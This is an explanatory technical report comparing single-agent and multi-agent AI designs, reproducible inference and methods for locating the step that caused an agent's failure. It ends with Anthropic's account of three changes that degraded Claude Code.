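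The Azure agent is harder to reconcile with fixed logic, because it acts on live services and not just on data. For many of Microsoft's internal teams, it could investigate and resolve about half of all incidents by itself. People review its proposed code changes before merging them, and Microsoft says they also approve other actions "when required". Microsoft, which sells the agent, reports that the agent has mitigated more than 35,000 incidents across the company's own services. But that count doesn't show how often the agent made matters worse, which a company would need to know before letting such an agent repair its systems unsupervised.

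Some disagreement remains even for similar work. Salesforce advises developers to put every decision they can into code and leave the rest to the model. Vercel advises starting with a model, files and a goal, and adding structure only when it proves necessary. Salesforce also divides work among specialised subagents, an approach Microsoft's team largely gave up. Agentforce can fix the routes between subagents in code, which may prevent the endless handoffs Microsoft saw, but a fixed route can't help with a case nobody foresaw. None of the three companies has published a test of both approaches on the same task.

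## Anthropic's research agents and Cognition's case for a single agent

Microsoft's Azure team gave up most of its specialised agents because cases got lost when one agent handed them to the next. In June 2025, two other companies had published apparently opposite advice, one day apart, about dividing work among agents. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advised developers not to split up a task. Anthropic described a research product that splits its tasks among several agents and reported that it far outperformed a single agent.

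### How Anthropic's Research feature works

Claude's Research feature answers open-ended questions by searching the web and the user's connected apps. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes how the feature works. A lead agent makes a plan and saves it to memory, because the system cuts off context beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. It then starts subagents, usually three to five at once, and gives each one part of the question. Each subagent searches with its own context and sends back condensed findings. The lead agent reads them and decides whether to start more subagents. Finally, another agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

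In one test, the task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent divided the work among subagents, which found the answers. A single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

On Anthropic's internal evaluation, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic doesn't give the scores behind it. If the scale ends at 100%, the single agent scored at most 52.6%, which left the team plenty of room to improve on it.

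In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system costs nearly four times as much as a single agent. Anthropic believes multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

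Anthropic doesn't report giving the single agent the same number of tokens, so some of the 90.2% gain may come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work. But a single agent can use only so many tokens before its context fills up. Willison (2025) had doubted that running several prompts in parallel was worth the effort, but he changed his mind after reading Anthropic's account. He saw getting around the context limit as the main benefit.

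### What became harder, and what engineers built

Early versions of the lead agent sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. They also gave subagents vague instructions. Asked to research "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 car chip shortage while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The engineers taught the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format, suggested tools and sources, and clear boundaries. They also added rules about effort to its prompt, such as one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, or two to four subagents for a comparison.

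Small changes to the lead agent could alter the subagents' behaviour in ways the engineers didn't predict. The lead agent writes the subagents' instructions, so rewording its prompt can change what they search for, and therefore what the lead agent reads and does next. An engineer who tests only the lead agent's first plan would miss most of these effects.

Failures were also hard to diagnose. Users complained that agents were "not finding obvious information", but the engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was a bad query, a poor source or a broken tool until they added full tracing of live runs. They also monitored patterns in the agents' decisions and interactions, but didn't look at the contents of individual conversations, to protect users' privacy. This monitoring could reveal a sudden rise in the number of subagents, but probably not that one of them had misread a web page. Finding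 which agent in a team caused a failure is a separate research problem.

Restarting a long run from the beginning after an error is expensive and frustrates users, so Anthropic's engineers built a system that saves regular checkpoints and resumes the agent from where the error occurred. Ordinary code retries failed operations. The system also notifies the agent when a tool is failing, and Anthropic found that agents adapted to this surprisingly well. Resuming preserves finished work, but it would also preserve any mistaken conclusions already in the agent's context.

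Updates were a problem because agents could be anywhere in a task when new code arrived. For example, if an update renamed a search tool while an agent was halfway through a report, the agent's next call to that tool would fail because its context still contained the old name. Anthropic uses *rainbow deployments*, which run the old and new versions side by side while engineers gradually shift traffic to the new one, so running agents can continue undisturbed.

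Anthropic also accepted some delay to keep coordination simple. The lead agent waits for each group of subagents to finish, so it can't redirect them midway, and one slow search can delay the whole process. Letting agents work asynchronously would remove this delay but make it harder to keep their information consistent and stop errors from spreading.

### Cognition's argument for a single agent

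Cognition co-founder Walden Yan made the company's case for a single agent in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). He imagines an agent that has to build a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The agent assigns the background art to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that doesn't move like the one in Flappy Bird. A final agent then has to combine two pieces that don't fit.

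Yan argues that copying the original request to both subagents isn't enough. In a real product, the request is usually part of a longer conversation, and the main agent may have read files or called tools before dividing the work. Any of those details could affect what a subtask means, so his first principle is to share full traces between agents, not just individual messages.

Even with the full history, neither subagent can see what the other is doing while they work. One may draw a cartoon bird and the other a realistic background, because nobody specified a style. Yan's second principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and that conflicting decisions lead to bad results. He recommends that developers by default rule out any design that breaks either principle.

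The simplest design that satisfies both is a single agent that does everything in sequence and can see all its earlier decisions. It is also easier to debug, since an engineer can follow one trace instead of comparing several. For tasks too long for one context, Yan suggests a second model that compresses the history into key events and decisions. He warns that this is hard to get right. A compressed history could also lose details, as a message between agents could.

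Yan offers examples and experience but no measurements. One example is an older method of editing code, in which a large model described a change and a small model rewrote the file. The small model often misread slight ambiguities in the description, so developers increasingly had one model both choose and make the edit. He also points out that Anthropic used subagents cautiously in Claude Code at the time. The subagents usually answered questions instead of writing code, and they didn't work in parallel with the main agent.

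The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. Anthropic wrote that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. Yan expected collaboration between agents to become practical as single agents got better at communicating with people.

### Google's comparison of five arrangements

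Kim, Gu and colleagues from Google and MIT (2025) tested the question more systematically in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In the independent arrangement, three agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In the centralised one, an orchestrator directs three subagents and checks their work, much as in Anthropic's design. In the decentralised one, three agents debate. The hybrid adds some direct communication between subagents to the centralised arrangement.

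The first version of the study in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) covered 180 combinations of model, arrangement and test, and found that using a team of agents instead of one helped greatly on parallel tasks but hurt on sequential ones. A later version added two tests of programming and command-line work, bringing the total to 260 combinations. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the same prompts and tools throughout. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and each team's relative change from it.

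| Test | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news, another can read company filings and a third can study operations, and none needs the others' results to start. The Minecraft tasks don't divide well. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages between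 them used up the budget.

Debating agents did slightly better than the single agent on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The software and command-line results are much less certain, because each comes from 20 tasks, and the margin of error for one model in one arrangement is typically 20 percentage points. The debating agents' 3.1% loss on software repair is therefore weak evidence for Yan's view. The study also didn't test building new software from parts that have to fit together, which was his main worry.

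Kim and colleagues say they gave single agents and teams equal budgets, which would make their comparison fairer than Anthropic's, but their other figures cast doubt on this. Single agents and centralised teams had nearly the same overall success rate, 46.6% and 46.3%, but the single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per token, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. Some of the gain in finance may therefore come from extra computing here too.

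### How errors spread in a team

The study's most striking figures are for "error amplification", which is 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for debating teams, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralised teams, compared with 1 for a single agent. It would be easy to conclude that independent teams make 17 times as many mistakes. But Kim and colleagues estimated these figures from the text of the traces, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They also calculated a simpler ratio from the results:

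error ratio = (1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)

The ratio of a team's failure rate to the single agent's is typically about 1.1 to 1.3, but it varies with the task. It was 0.57 (0.369/0.651) for the centralised team on financial analysis and 1.92 (0.830/0.432) for the independent team in Minecraft.

Independent agents never communicate, so they can't mislead one another. But their errors remain because nobody compares their answers before the system combines them. An orchestrator can catch some of these errors. Centralised teams left out necessary context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Teams that communicate can also misread messages or assign work badly, which a single agent can't do. This happened in 1.8% of cases with centralised teams and 12.4% with hybrids, which had the most complicated communication.

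Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the statistical support is weaker than that suggests. The relevant term in their model measures whether extra agents help less when a single agent already does well, and it is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis allows for similarities among results from the same test. The term that remains significant shows only that teams also tend to do well on tasks that a single agent does well. The Minecraft tasks are both sequential and above the 45% line, so it is unclear from their results which of these properties made teams do worse.

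The model's predictions were also poor for newer systems. It predicted that the hybrid arrangement would do best on web research for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, but another arrangement did better for each. The best team improved on the single agent by 6.7% for GPT-5.2 and by about 40% for the two Gemini models.

### What the companies did next

Anthropic became more cautious about multi-agent systems in general. Its *Building multi-agent systems* (January 2026) advises starting with one agent. It describes teams that spent months on elaborate designs, then found that better prompts for a single agent worked just as well. Anthropic now says multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks. It recommends several agents when irrelevant material would clutter one agent's context, when work can run in parallel, or when specialised tools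 or instructions help.

Anthropic's advice on coding was close to Yan's. In one experiment, Anthropic split software work among planner, implementer, tester and reviewer agents, which spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic compared this to a "telephone game", in which each handoff loses information. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a session with Yan, had made the same comparison. Anthropic recommends that the agent that writes a feature also write its tests, because it already has the reasoning behind each choice.

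Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) adds that agents working on the same code may edit the same file or make incompatible changes. By then, Claude Code's subagents searched large codebases in the background while the main agent kept working, but the main agent still wrote the code.

By April 2026, Cognition had become more favorable to multi-agent designs. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reported that some now worked, mostly those in which one agent does all the writing and others advise it. In one design, a separate agent reviews the code that Devin writes and finds an average of two bugs per pull request (a proposed code change), about 58% of them severe. Yan gives no figures for false alarms or missed bugs.

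The reviewer works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code, which is in tension with Yan's earlier principle of sharing full traces. He explains that models make worse decisions as their context grows, and that a reviewer starting fresh may question an instruction the coding agent accepted, such as a user's request for an insecure design. The coding agent then uses its fuller knowledge of the task to decide which of the reviewer's objections to act on.

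Cognition also lets one Devin manage others. *Devin can now manage Devins* says the manager can correct the others mid-task and stop any that go off track. Anthropic's original lead agent couldn't do this. Yan reports that managers gave overly detailed orders about code they didn't know well, and that agents wrongly assumed the others could see what they saw. For work with a clear structure, Cognition's *Advanced mode* recommends coordinating the agents with a recorded script that can resume after an interruption. This puts a workflow around the agents, so an engineer can at least read the order in which they were supposed to work.

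In November 2026, Cognition launched Devin Bots, which manage teams of Devin agents for days or weeks. A Bot can build an Android version of an iPhone app and keep it up to date, Shao (2026) reports in *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet*. The Bots run on separate cloud computers, away from the passwords on engineers' laptops, and administrators choose which code and tools each Bot can use. By December, Cognition (2026) was calling Devin Bots its fastest-growing product.

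### How much the type of task explains

Whether agents are reading or writing explains much of the original disagreement. If two research subagents return conflicting facts, the lead agent can compare them before anyone acts, but when coding agents build on conflicting assumptions, somebody has to redo the work. The refund desk has both kinds of task. One agent could search the policy while another tracks the parcel, but if both could issue refunds, the customer might get paid twice.

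Anthropic found a large gain on research tasks, while Google's centralised teams gained almost nothing on theirs, so the type of task doesn't explain the difference. Google's agents used an average of only 4,800 tokens per attempt, with prompts not tuned for each model, whereas Anthropic had refined its prompts for one product. Either difference could matter, and a fair test would give a single agent and a team the same large token budget on the same questions.

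It is also unclear how much context agents should share. Anthropic's subagents send summaries, which keep the lead agent's context short but can omit important details. Yan first wanted agents to share everything, then found that a reviewer did better without the earlier context. He now lists transferring context without overwhelming the receiver as an unsolved problem.

Finally, better models could make teams of agents less useful or more so. Google's results suggest that a strong single agent gains little from working with other agents, although the evidence for a fixed threshold is weak. Cognition is betting that better models will coordinate well enough to take on larger projects. Both could hold if customers keep assigning work that is too big for one agent. The growth of Devin Bots shows that customers want to try this, but it doesn't show how often the agents' changes conflict or how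 long engineers spend resolving the conflicts.

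## Reproducing a failed run and finding the step that caused it

Anthropic's engineers couldn't tell why their research agents missed obvious information until they recorded full traces of live runs. But a trace only shows what an agent did once. To fix a fault, an engineer usually has to reproduce the failure and find the step that caused it. Teams that run their own models can now reproduce failures fairly well, with some loss of speed. Automated tools for finding the step that caused a failure are right about half the time at best.

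### Why the same prompt can get different answers

A language model gives every possible next token a score. Temperature zero turns off deliberate randomness, so the software always picks the token with the highest score, and the same prompt should produce the same text every time. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. It sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

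The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A model computes its scores with a vast number of such additions, so a different order can change a score slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

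Thinking Machines Lab showed that the order changes with the number of requests the server is handling. Engineers had often blamed the many cores of a graphics chip (GPU), which finish their work at unpredictable times, but a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time. Servers process requests from different users together, in batches. When the batch is large, each core can do a whole sum alone. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds up the parts. The refund agent might therefore treat the same customer differently at midnight and at noon, because fewer people are using the server at midnight.

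### The fix and its cost

The lab rewrote the operations that involve long sums to add in the same order whatever the batch size. Attention, in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, was the hardest to rewrite. The usual software divides the earlier tokens into as many equal pieces as it needs to keep the cores busy, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250. The new version fixes the size of a piece instead, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

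In a speed test, vLLM, a popular program for running models on a server, took 26 seconds in its normal mode and 42 seconds in the improved deterministic version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, a rival program, and recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging. Determinism can also slow other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needed determinism forced its whole batch onto the slower routines and cut the batch's throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding as a fix with less slowdown, because most standard routines already give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch keeps the same shape.

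vLLM and SGLang now offer deterministic modes, but users have to switch them on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its version as beta and lists dozens of models its developers have tested. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains how to set a random seed, which makes runs repeatable even above temperature zero. These are server settings, so a team that uses a model through another company's API depends on that company to provide them.

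The modes also fail in some cases. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the models' raw scores under different server conditions. With vLLM's mode, the scores for Llama 3.1 8B matched every time. For Gemma 3 4B, which isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, both programs' modes produced mismatches in every kind of test. A mismatch in the scores can change the chosen token, though it doesn't always.

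One of those tests closely resembles restarting an agent from a saved trace. The server has to read text in one pass that the model originally wrote one token at a time, and the two methods may add numbers in different orders. On Llama, SGLang's mode matched in all 384 comparisons with one set of attention routines but in only 3 of 384 with another. Qin and colleagues built a server, also called Vosti, that matched in all 5,488 comparisons, and they used proof-checking software to verify its design. It is still slower than the normal modes of vLLM and SGLang.

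### Why repeatable doesn't mean predictable

A deterministic server guarantees the same output only for exactly the same input. It doesn't let anyone predict that output before the run, or predict what the agent will do if the customer writes "my kettle came cracked" instead of "my kettle arrived cracked". People can predict what the refund workflow's date check will do by reading it, but they can't predict a model's output that way, even if the model is deterministic.

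Determinism can hide a fault. Suppose an agent refunds the wrong amount in one run out of ten. If a team tests the case in five independent runs on an ordinary server, it has a 41% chance of seeing the fault at least once (1 − 0.9^5). On a deterministic server with a fixed seed, all five runs are identical, so the chance is 10%. To estimate how often the agent fails, the team has to vary the seed, and it should save each run's seed so that it can repeat the failures.

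### Recording and replaying tool results

Even a perfectly repeatable model will act differently if its tools return something new because the parcel has moved, a web page has changed, or somebody has edited the refund policy. During a replay, the harness therefore usually returns the results saved in the trace instead of calling the tools. This also stops the replay from paying the customer a second time.

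How much to replay depends on what the engineer wants to know. If the harness replays both the tool results and the model's outputs, the run repeats exactly, even when the model runs behind another company's API. That is enough to find a bug in the agent's ordinary code, such as a tool that misreads prices. If the harness replays only the tool results and the model generates new outputs, the engineer can see whether it makes the same choice. Running one step 20 times this way would show whether the model makes a bad choice often or only rarely.

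Once the agent makes a call that it didn't make in the original run, the recording has no response to return, and the engineer needs a live tool or a convincing simulation of one. This is bound to happen when she corrects a step to see whether the run would have succeeded, because the correction is meant to change what the agent does next.

According to Huo and colleagues, current testing frameworks barely support replay. Several products record traces, but they mostly work separately from the software that runs a team's tests. As a result, an engineer who spots a bad sequence of tool calls while debugging rarely turns it into an automated test.

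### An error that appears after its cause

Suppose a customer writes on 20 May that her new glass kettle has cracked and she wants a refund. She has bought two kettles from the shop this year.

| Step | Agent's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search her orders for "kettle" | A-118: steel kettle, delivered 2 March. A-164: glass kettle, delivered 9 May |
| 2 | Open order A-118 | $38, delivered 2 March |
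| 3 | Search the refund policy | Refunds within 30 days of delivery |
| 4 | Track the parcel for A-118 | Delivered 2 March, signed for |
| 5 | Request a refund on A-118 | Error: refund period has ended |
| 6 | Request it again, adding "item faulty" | Error: refund period has ended |
| 7 | Write to the customer | Refund refused |

The agent opened the wrong order at step 2, but nothing in the result of that step looks like a mistake. Steps 3 and 4 are also sensible for a customer asking about A-118. The error messages at steps 5 and 6 are the obvious place to start looking, and an engineer who started there might suspect the date check, even though it worked.

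In a failed run, later steps often look worse than the step that introduced the mistake, so a method that scores each step separately tends to pick one that is too late. Do, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this problem "downstream contamination" in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*

### How Who&When defined the decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could find the faulty step themselves. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents. An algorithm designed most of the teams, and their runs last at most ten steps. The remaining runs come from Microsoft's hand-designed team, Magentic-One, and last up to 130 steps.

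The researchers call a mistake *decisive* if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ^(i,t) be the same run after somebody corrects what agent i did at step t. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the cause. In the kettle trace, that is step 2.

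Three experts labeled the benchmark by reading the logs and judging which correction would have worked, without rerunning the agents. This took them 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per run, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of runs. The best method for identifying the step was right in 14.2%, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing. GPT-4o identified the agent most accurately when it read the whole log at once, and the step most accurately when it read one step at a time. For the longest logs, hardly any of the identified steps were right. The methods were more useful when their results were combined across runs. All of them correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures, so a team would at least know where to start.

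### Newer methods

Accuracy on Who&When has risen a good deal since then. The table shows how often each method named the exact step.

| Method | Algorithm-designed teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| AgenTracer | about 37% | about 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| FALAT (June 2026) | 46.0% | 29.1% |
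| SOAP (October 2026) | 47.6% | 34.5% |

AgenTracer is a small model trained specifically to find the step that caused a failure. Its training data was about 2,500 failed runs with the faulty step marked, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). Its figures in the table are calculated from the margins by which *FALAT* (2026) reports beating it. FALAT's method searches backwards from each step to the earlier steps it depended on.

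SOAP, the method that Do and colleagues developed, doesn't ask a model for its opinion. It runs a small open model over the trace and scores each step by how poorly the model's internal representation of it fits common patterns. It then raises the score of any step that suspicious later steps relied on:

final score = own score + γ × average score of later steps that drew on it

The average gives more weight to the later steps that drew most on the earlier step, and SOAP estimates how much each one did from the model's attention. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much blame to pass back. In the kettle trace, steps 5 and 6 might score highest at first, but both depend on the choice of order at step 2, so their scores would raise step 2's score.

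The studies used different test runs and settings, so small differences in the table mean little. SOAP's result for Magentic-One comes from about 29 runs, and it got roughly ten of them right. On another set of Magentic-One failures, SOAP scored 23.2%, while a method that prompts GPT-4o scored 28.3%.

### TrajAudit and failures in coding

The step that caused a failure is harder to find with coding agents because their runs are longer and full of irrelevant output. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) collected 102 failed runs, averaging 52 steps, into a benchmark called RootSE. Two annotators marked the earliest decisive error in each run, with substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is full agreement).

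TrajAudit, released in May 2026, starts with the error message from the failed test and guesses which phase of the work went wrong. It hides most of the tool output, keeping code changes and any output that contains words such as "exception". A model then looks for the step that caused the failure and can reopen any hidden output it needs. On average TrajAudit hid the output of 94.6% of steps, and the model reopened about a fifth of those.

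With Claude Sonnet 4.5, TrajAudit identified the exact step in 52.0% of runs and came within three steps in 65.7%. The same model identified the exact step in 24.5% of runs when it just read the whole log. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, TrajAudit reached 55.9%. The comparison doesn't include AgenTracer because its developers haven't released the trained model.

When TrajAudit named the wrong step, 81% of the time it named one after the true step, with an average delay of 14.5 steps. It found only 19% to 26% of errors in the first fifth of a run, depending on the model, compared with 54% to 57% of those near the middle. Many early errors are misunderstandings in the agent's plan, which leave no sign in the code until much later. The written plan may also be an unreliable guide to what the agent does. An engineer using such a tool should therefore read backwards from the step it names.

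Wang and colleagues also checked their labels more directly than the Who&When researchers did. For 30 of the runs, they corrected the marked step and resumed the agent from there, and it succeeded every time. This is good evidence that the marked steps mattered. But they don't report resuming the same runs without the correction, and an agent that failed once may succeed on a second try by luck.

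### When several repairs would have worked

Any one of four changes would have got the customer her refund for the kettle. The agent could have opened A-164 at step 2, noticed at step 4 that it was tracking a steel kettle, or gone back to the search results after the first error message. A programmer could also have made the search tool return an instruction to ask the customer whenever two orders match.

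Calling step 2 "the" cause is therefore a convention, though a reasonable one, since fixing the earliest error avoids the wasted work that follows. But the shop might do better to change the search tool, which would help other customers with two similar orders. In Amazon's experiment, step records likewise pointed to a badly ordered procedure, and the remedy was to rewrite it.

The formal definition also has a problem, because Zhang and colleagues assume that after the correction, the later steps are corrected too. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in almost any failed run decisive, even if the agent noticed and fixed it a moment later. The alternative is to let the agent continue by itself after the correction, as Wang and colleagues did, but then the outcome depends partly on chance. If correcting step 2 raises the success rate from 20% to 70%, and correcting step 4 raises it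 to 60%, one rerun of each isn't enough to tell which correction matters more.

A team could instead measure how much correcting each step raises the success rate, and so estimate how much every step contributed to the failure rather than identify a single cause. But doing 20 reruns for each step of a 52-step coding run would take 1,040 reruns. Wang and colleagues cite a price of nearly a dollar per full run, so diagnosing one failure could cost several hundred dollars, even though most reruns would start partway through.

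Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, instead define the decisive step as the one after which success became impossible. They looked for it in 596 failed runs from τ-bench by replaying the agents' changes to the shop or airline database and checking after each one whether the right outcome was still possible. Only 66 runs, or 11.1%, had such a step. In the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded.

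The kettle run is one of the others, since the agent could still have refunded A-164 at the end. For such cases, Naagarajan and Streif mark the point where the agent gave up, here its last tool call at step 6. Under the Who&When definition, the answer is step 2. The 11.1% therefore means that two benchmarks can give different "correct" answers for the same trace, not that most failures lack a cause.

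The choice of definition can also make a useless method look good. Where most agents gave up, a rule that always named the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best such rule. On Who&When, always naming the first step scores 15.9% for the algorithm-designed teams, and always naming the last step scores 12% for Magentic-One. GPT-4o's 8.8% in 2025 was lower than both of these scores, but the best recent methods are well above them, so most of the progress in the table is probably real.

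Researchers often avoid the problem of multiple causes by choosing simpler failures. Wang and colleagues discarded 262 of 364 otherwise suitable runs because more than one test had failed, which suggested more than one error. Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark described in *ReCast* (2026), has 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a successful run, so the cause is known. Real failures often have several errors. Naagarajan and Streif report that in TRAIL, a benchmark whose annotators marked every error they found, 81.1% of 143 traces contained more than one error and the average was about four.

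### Sorting failures by type

Developers can look for kinds of failure that keep happening instead of looking for a single step. MAST, a taxonomy by Cemri, Pan and colleagues based on more than 1,600 traces, sorts failures in multi-agent systems into 14 kinds in three groups. Some come from the system's design, as when an agent doesn't stop when it should. Others come from poor coordination, as when one agent doesn't share information that another needs. The rest come from failing to check the finished work properly.

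Huo and colleagues conclude from MAST that poor coordination and poor design do as much harm as the mistakes of individual models. Knowing the type of failure is sometimes more useful than knowing the step that caused it. Suppose one agent finds both kettle orders but reports only the first, and the agent that pays refunds doesn't ask whether there are others. Correcting either agent would have prevented the failure, so it is hard to settle which of them made the decisive error. If the same gap appears in 40 traces, the team knows it should change what the first agent reports. But the type of failure alone doesn't show which message or tool call to change, so an engineer still has to read some of the traces.

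### Are better models closing the gap?

Better models have helped, though less than better methods. In 2025, the reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 did not consistently beat GPT-4o on Who&When. Claude Sonnet 4 later did much better on the short runs without any special method, but found the right step in fewer than one in five Magentic-One runs. *FALAT* concludes that larger models alone don't reliably solve the problem. In TrajAudit's tests, switching from the weakest of five models to the strongest raised accuracy by 15.7 points, while giving Sonnet 4.5 the TrajAudit method instead of the raw log raised it by 27.5.

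None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the best achievable accuracy today may be well above 56%. Long runs also seem to be less of an obstacle than they were. TrajAudit found the exact step in 55.0% of runs with 71 or more steps, where the 2025 methods were rarely right. But more capable agents will stop making the easy mistakes, and the failures that remain may be harder to diagnose. A score of 100% also wouldn't be meaningful while expert annotators disagree about some of the answers.

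For now, an engineer can treat the step a tool identifies as a guess and test it by replay. She resumes the run from that step several times with the step corrected and the same number of times without the correction, then compares the results. This is practical for an agent that handles refunds, because she can run it on a copy of the database. It is much harder for an agent that has changed a live service, because she first has to restore the service to its state before the mistake.

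## Production failures that automated checks missed

Tools that look for the faulty step start from a run already known to have failed. But in production, an agent can work badly for weeks while its tests pass and its monitoring shows nothing wrong. Two accounts from 2026 describe such failures in detail. Anthropic explains how three changes made its coding agent, Claude Code, worse, and Wei Wu, an independent researcher, analyses 22 failures in a personal assistant that Wu built and runs.

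### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Undone | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Less intelligent work |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
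| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code |

Customers who called the models directly through the API did not have these problems. Willison (2026) concluded that the harness, not the models, caused them.

Anthropic deliberately lowered the reasoning effort, a setting that influences how long the model works through a problem before it acts, from "high" to "medium". On "high", Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, "medium" was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, called it a "sweet spot" for most users and pointed out that a dialog had announced the change. One user replied that they hadn't known about it until the quality "nosedived", and that they lost perhaps a day of work. Anthropic's tests had detected the loss of intelligence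 in this case, but the company misjudged how much users would mind it.

Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model has a record of why it made earlier edits. Once a session has been idle for a while, the text drops out of the prompt cache and caching stops saving money. Engineers therefore decided to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A programming mistake made Claude Code keep deleting it at every later turn.

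Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a payment fault and returns after lunch. The agent still has a record of editing the refund code, but its reason for choosing that edit, to avoid breaking the tax report, has been deleted. It might undo the edit or repeat it. If the developer sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent also lost its current reasoning. Anthropic believes the deletions also stopped the cache from working, which would explain why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

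The instruction to write less came with Opus 4.7, a new model that tends to be wordy. It limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

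### Why the tests and the staff missed them

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Princeton's tests showed that agents vary from run to run, so some users will get poor results even when nothing is newly broken. The complaints also didn't point to one cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the symptoms depended on when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on. For example, someone who never left a session idle would not have encountered the reasoning bug.

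Outsiders had even less evidence. One user's analysis of stored transcripts suggested that Claude's reasoning had shrunk by about two thirds by late February. Cherny replied that Claude Code had begun to leave the reasoning out of those transcripts, which had probably distorted the result. From 10 to 16 April, none of the three changes was active in the current version. People who had a bad experience that week may have been using an old version, had bad luck, or run into a problem that Anthropic didn't find.

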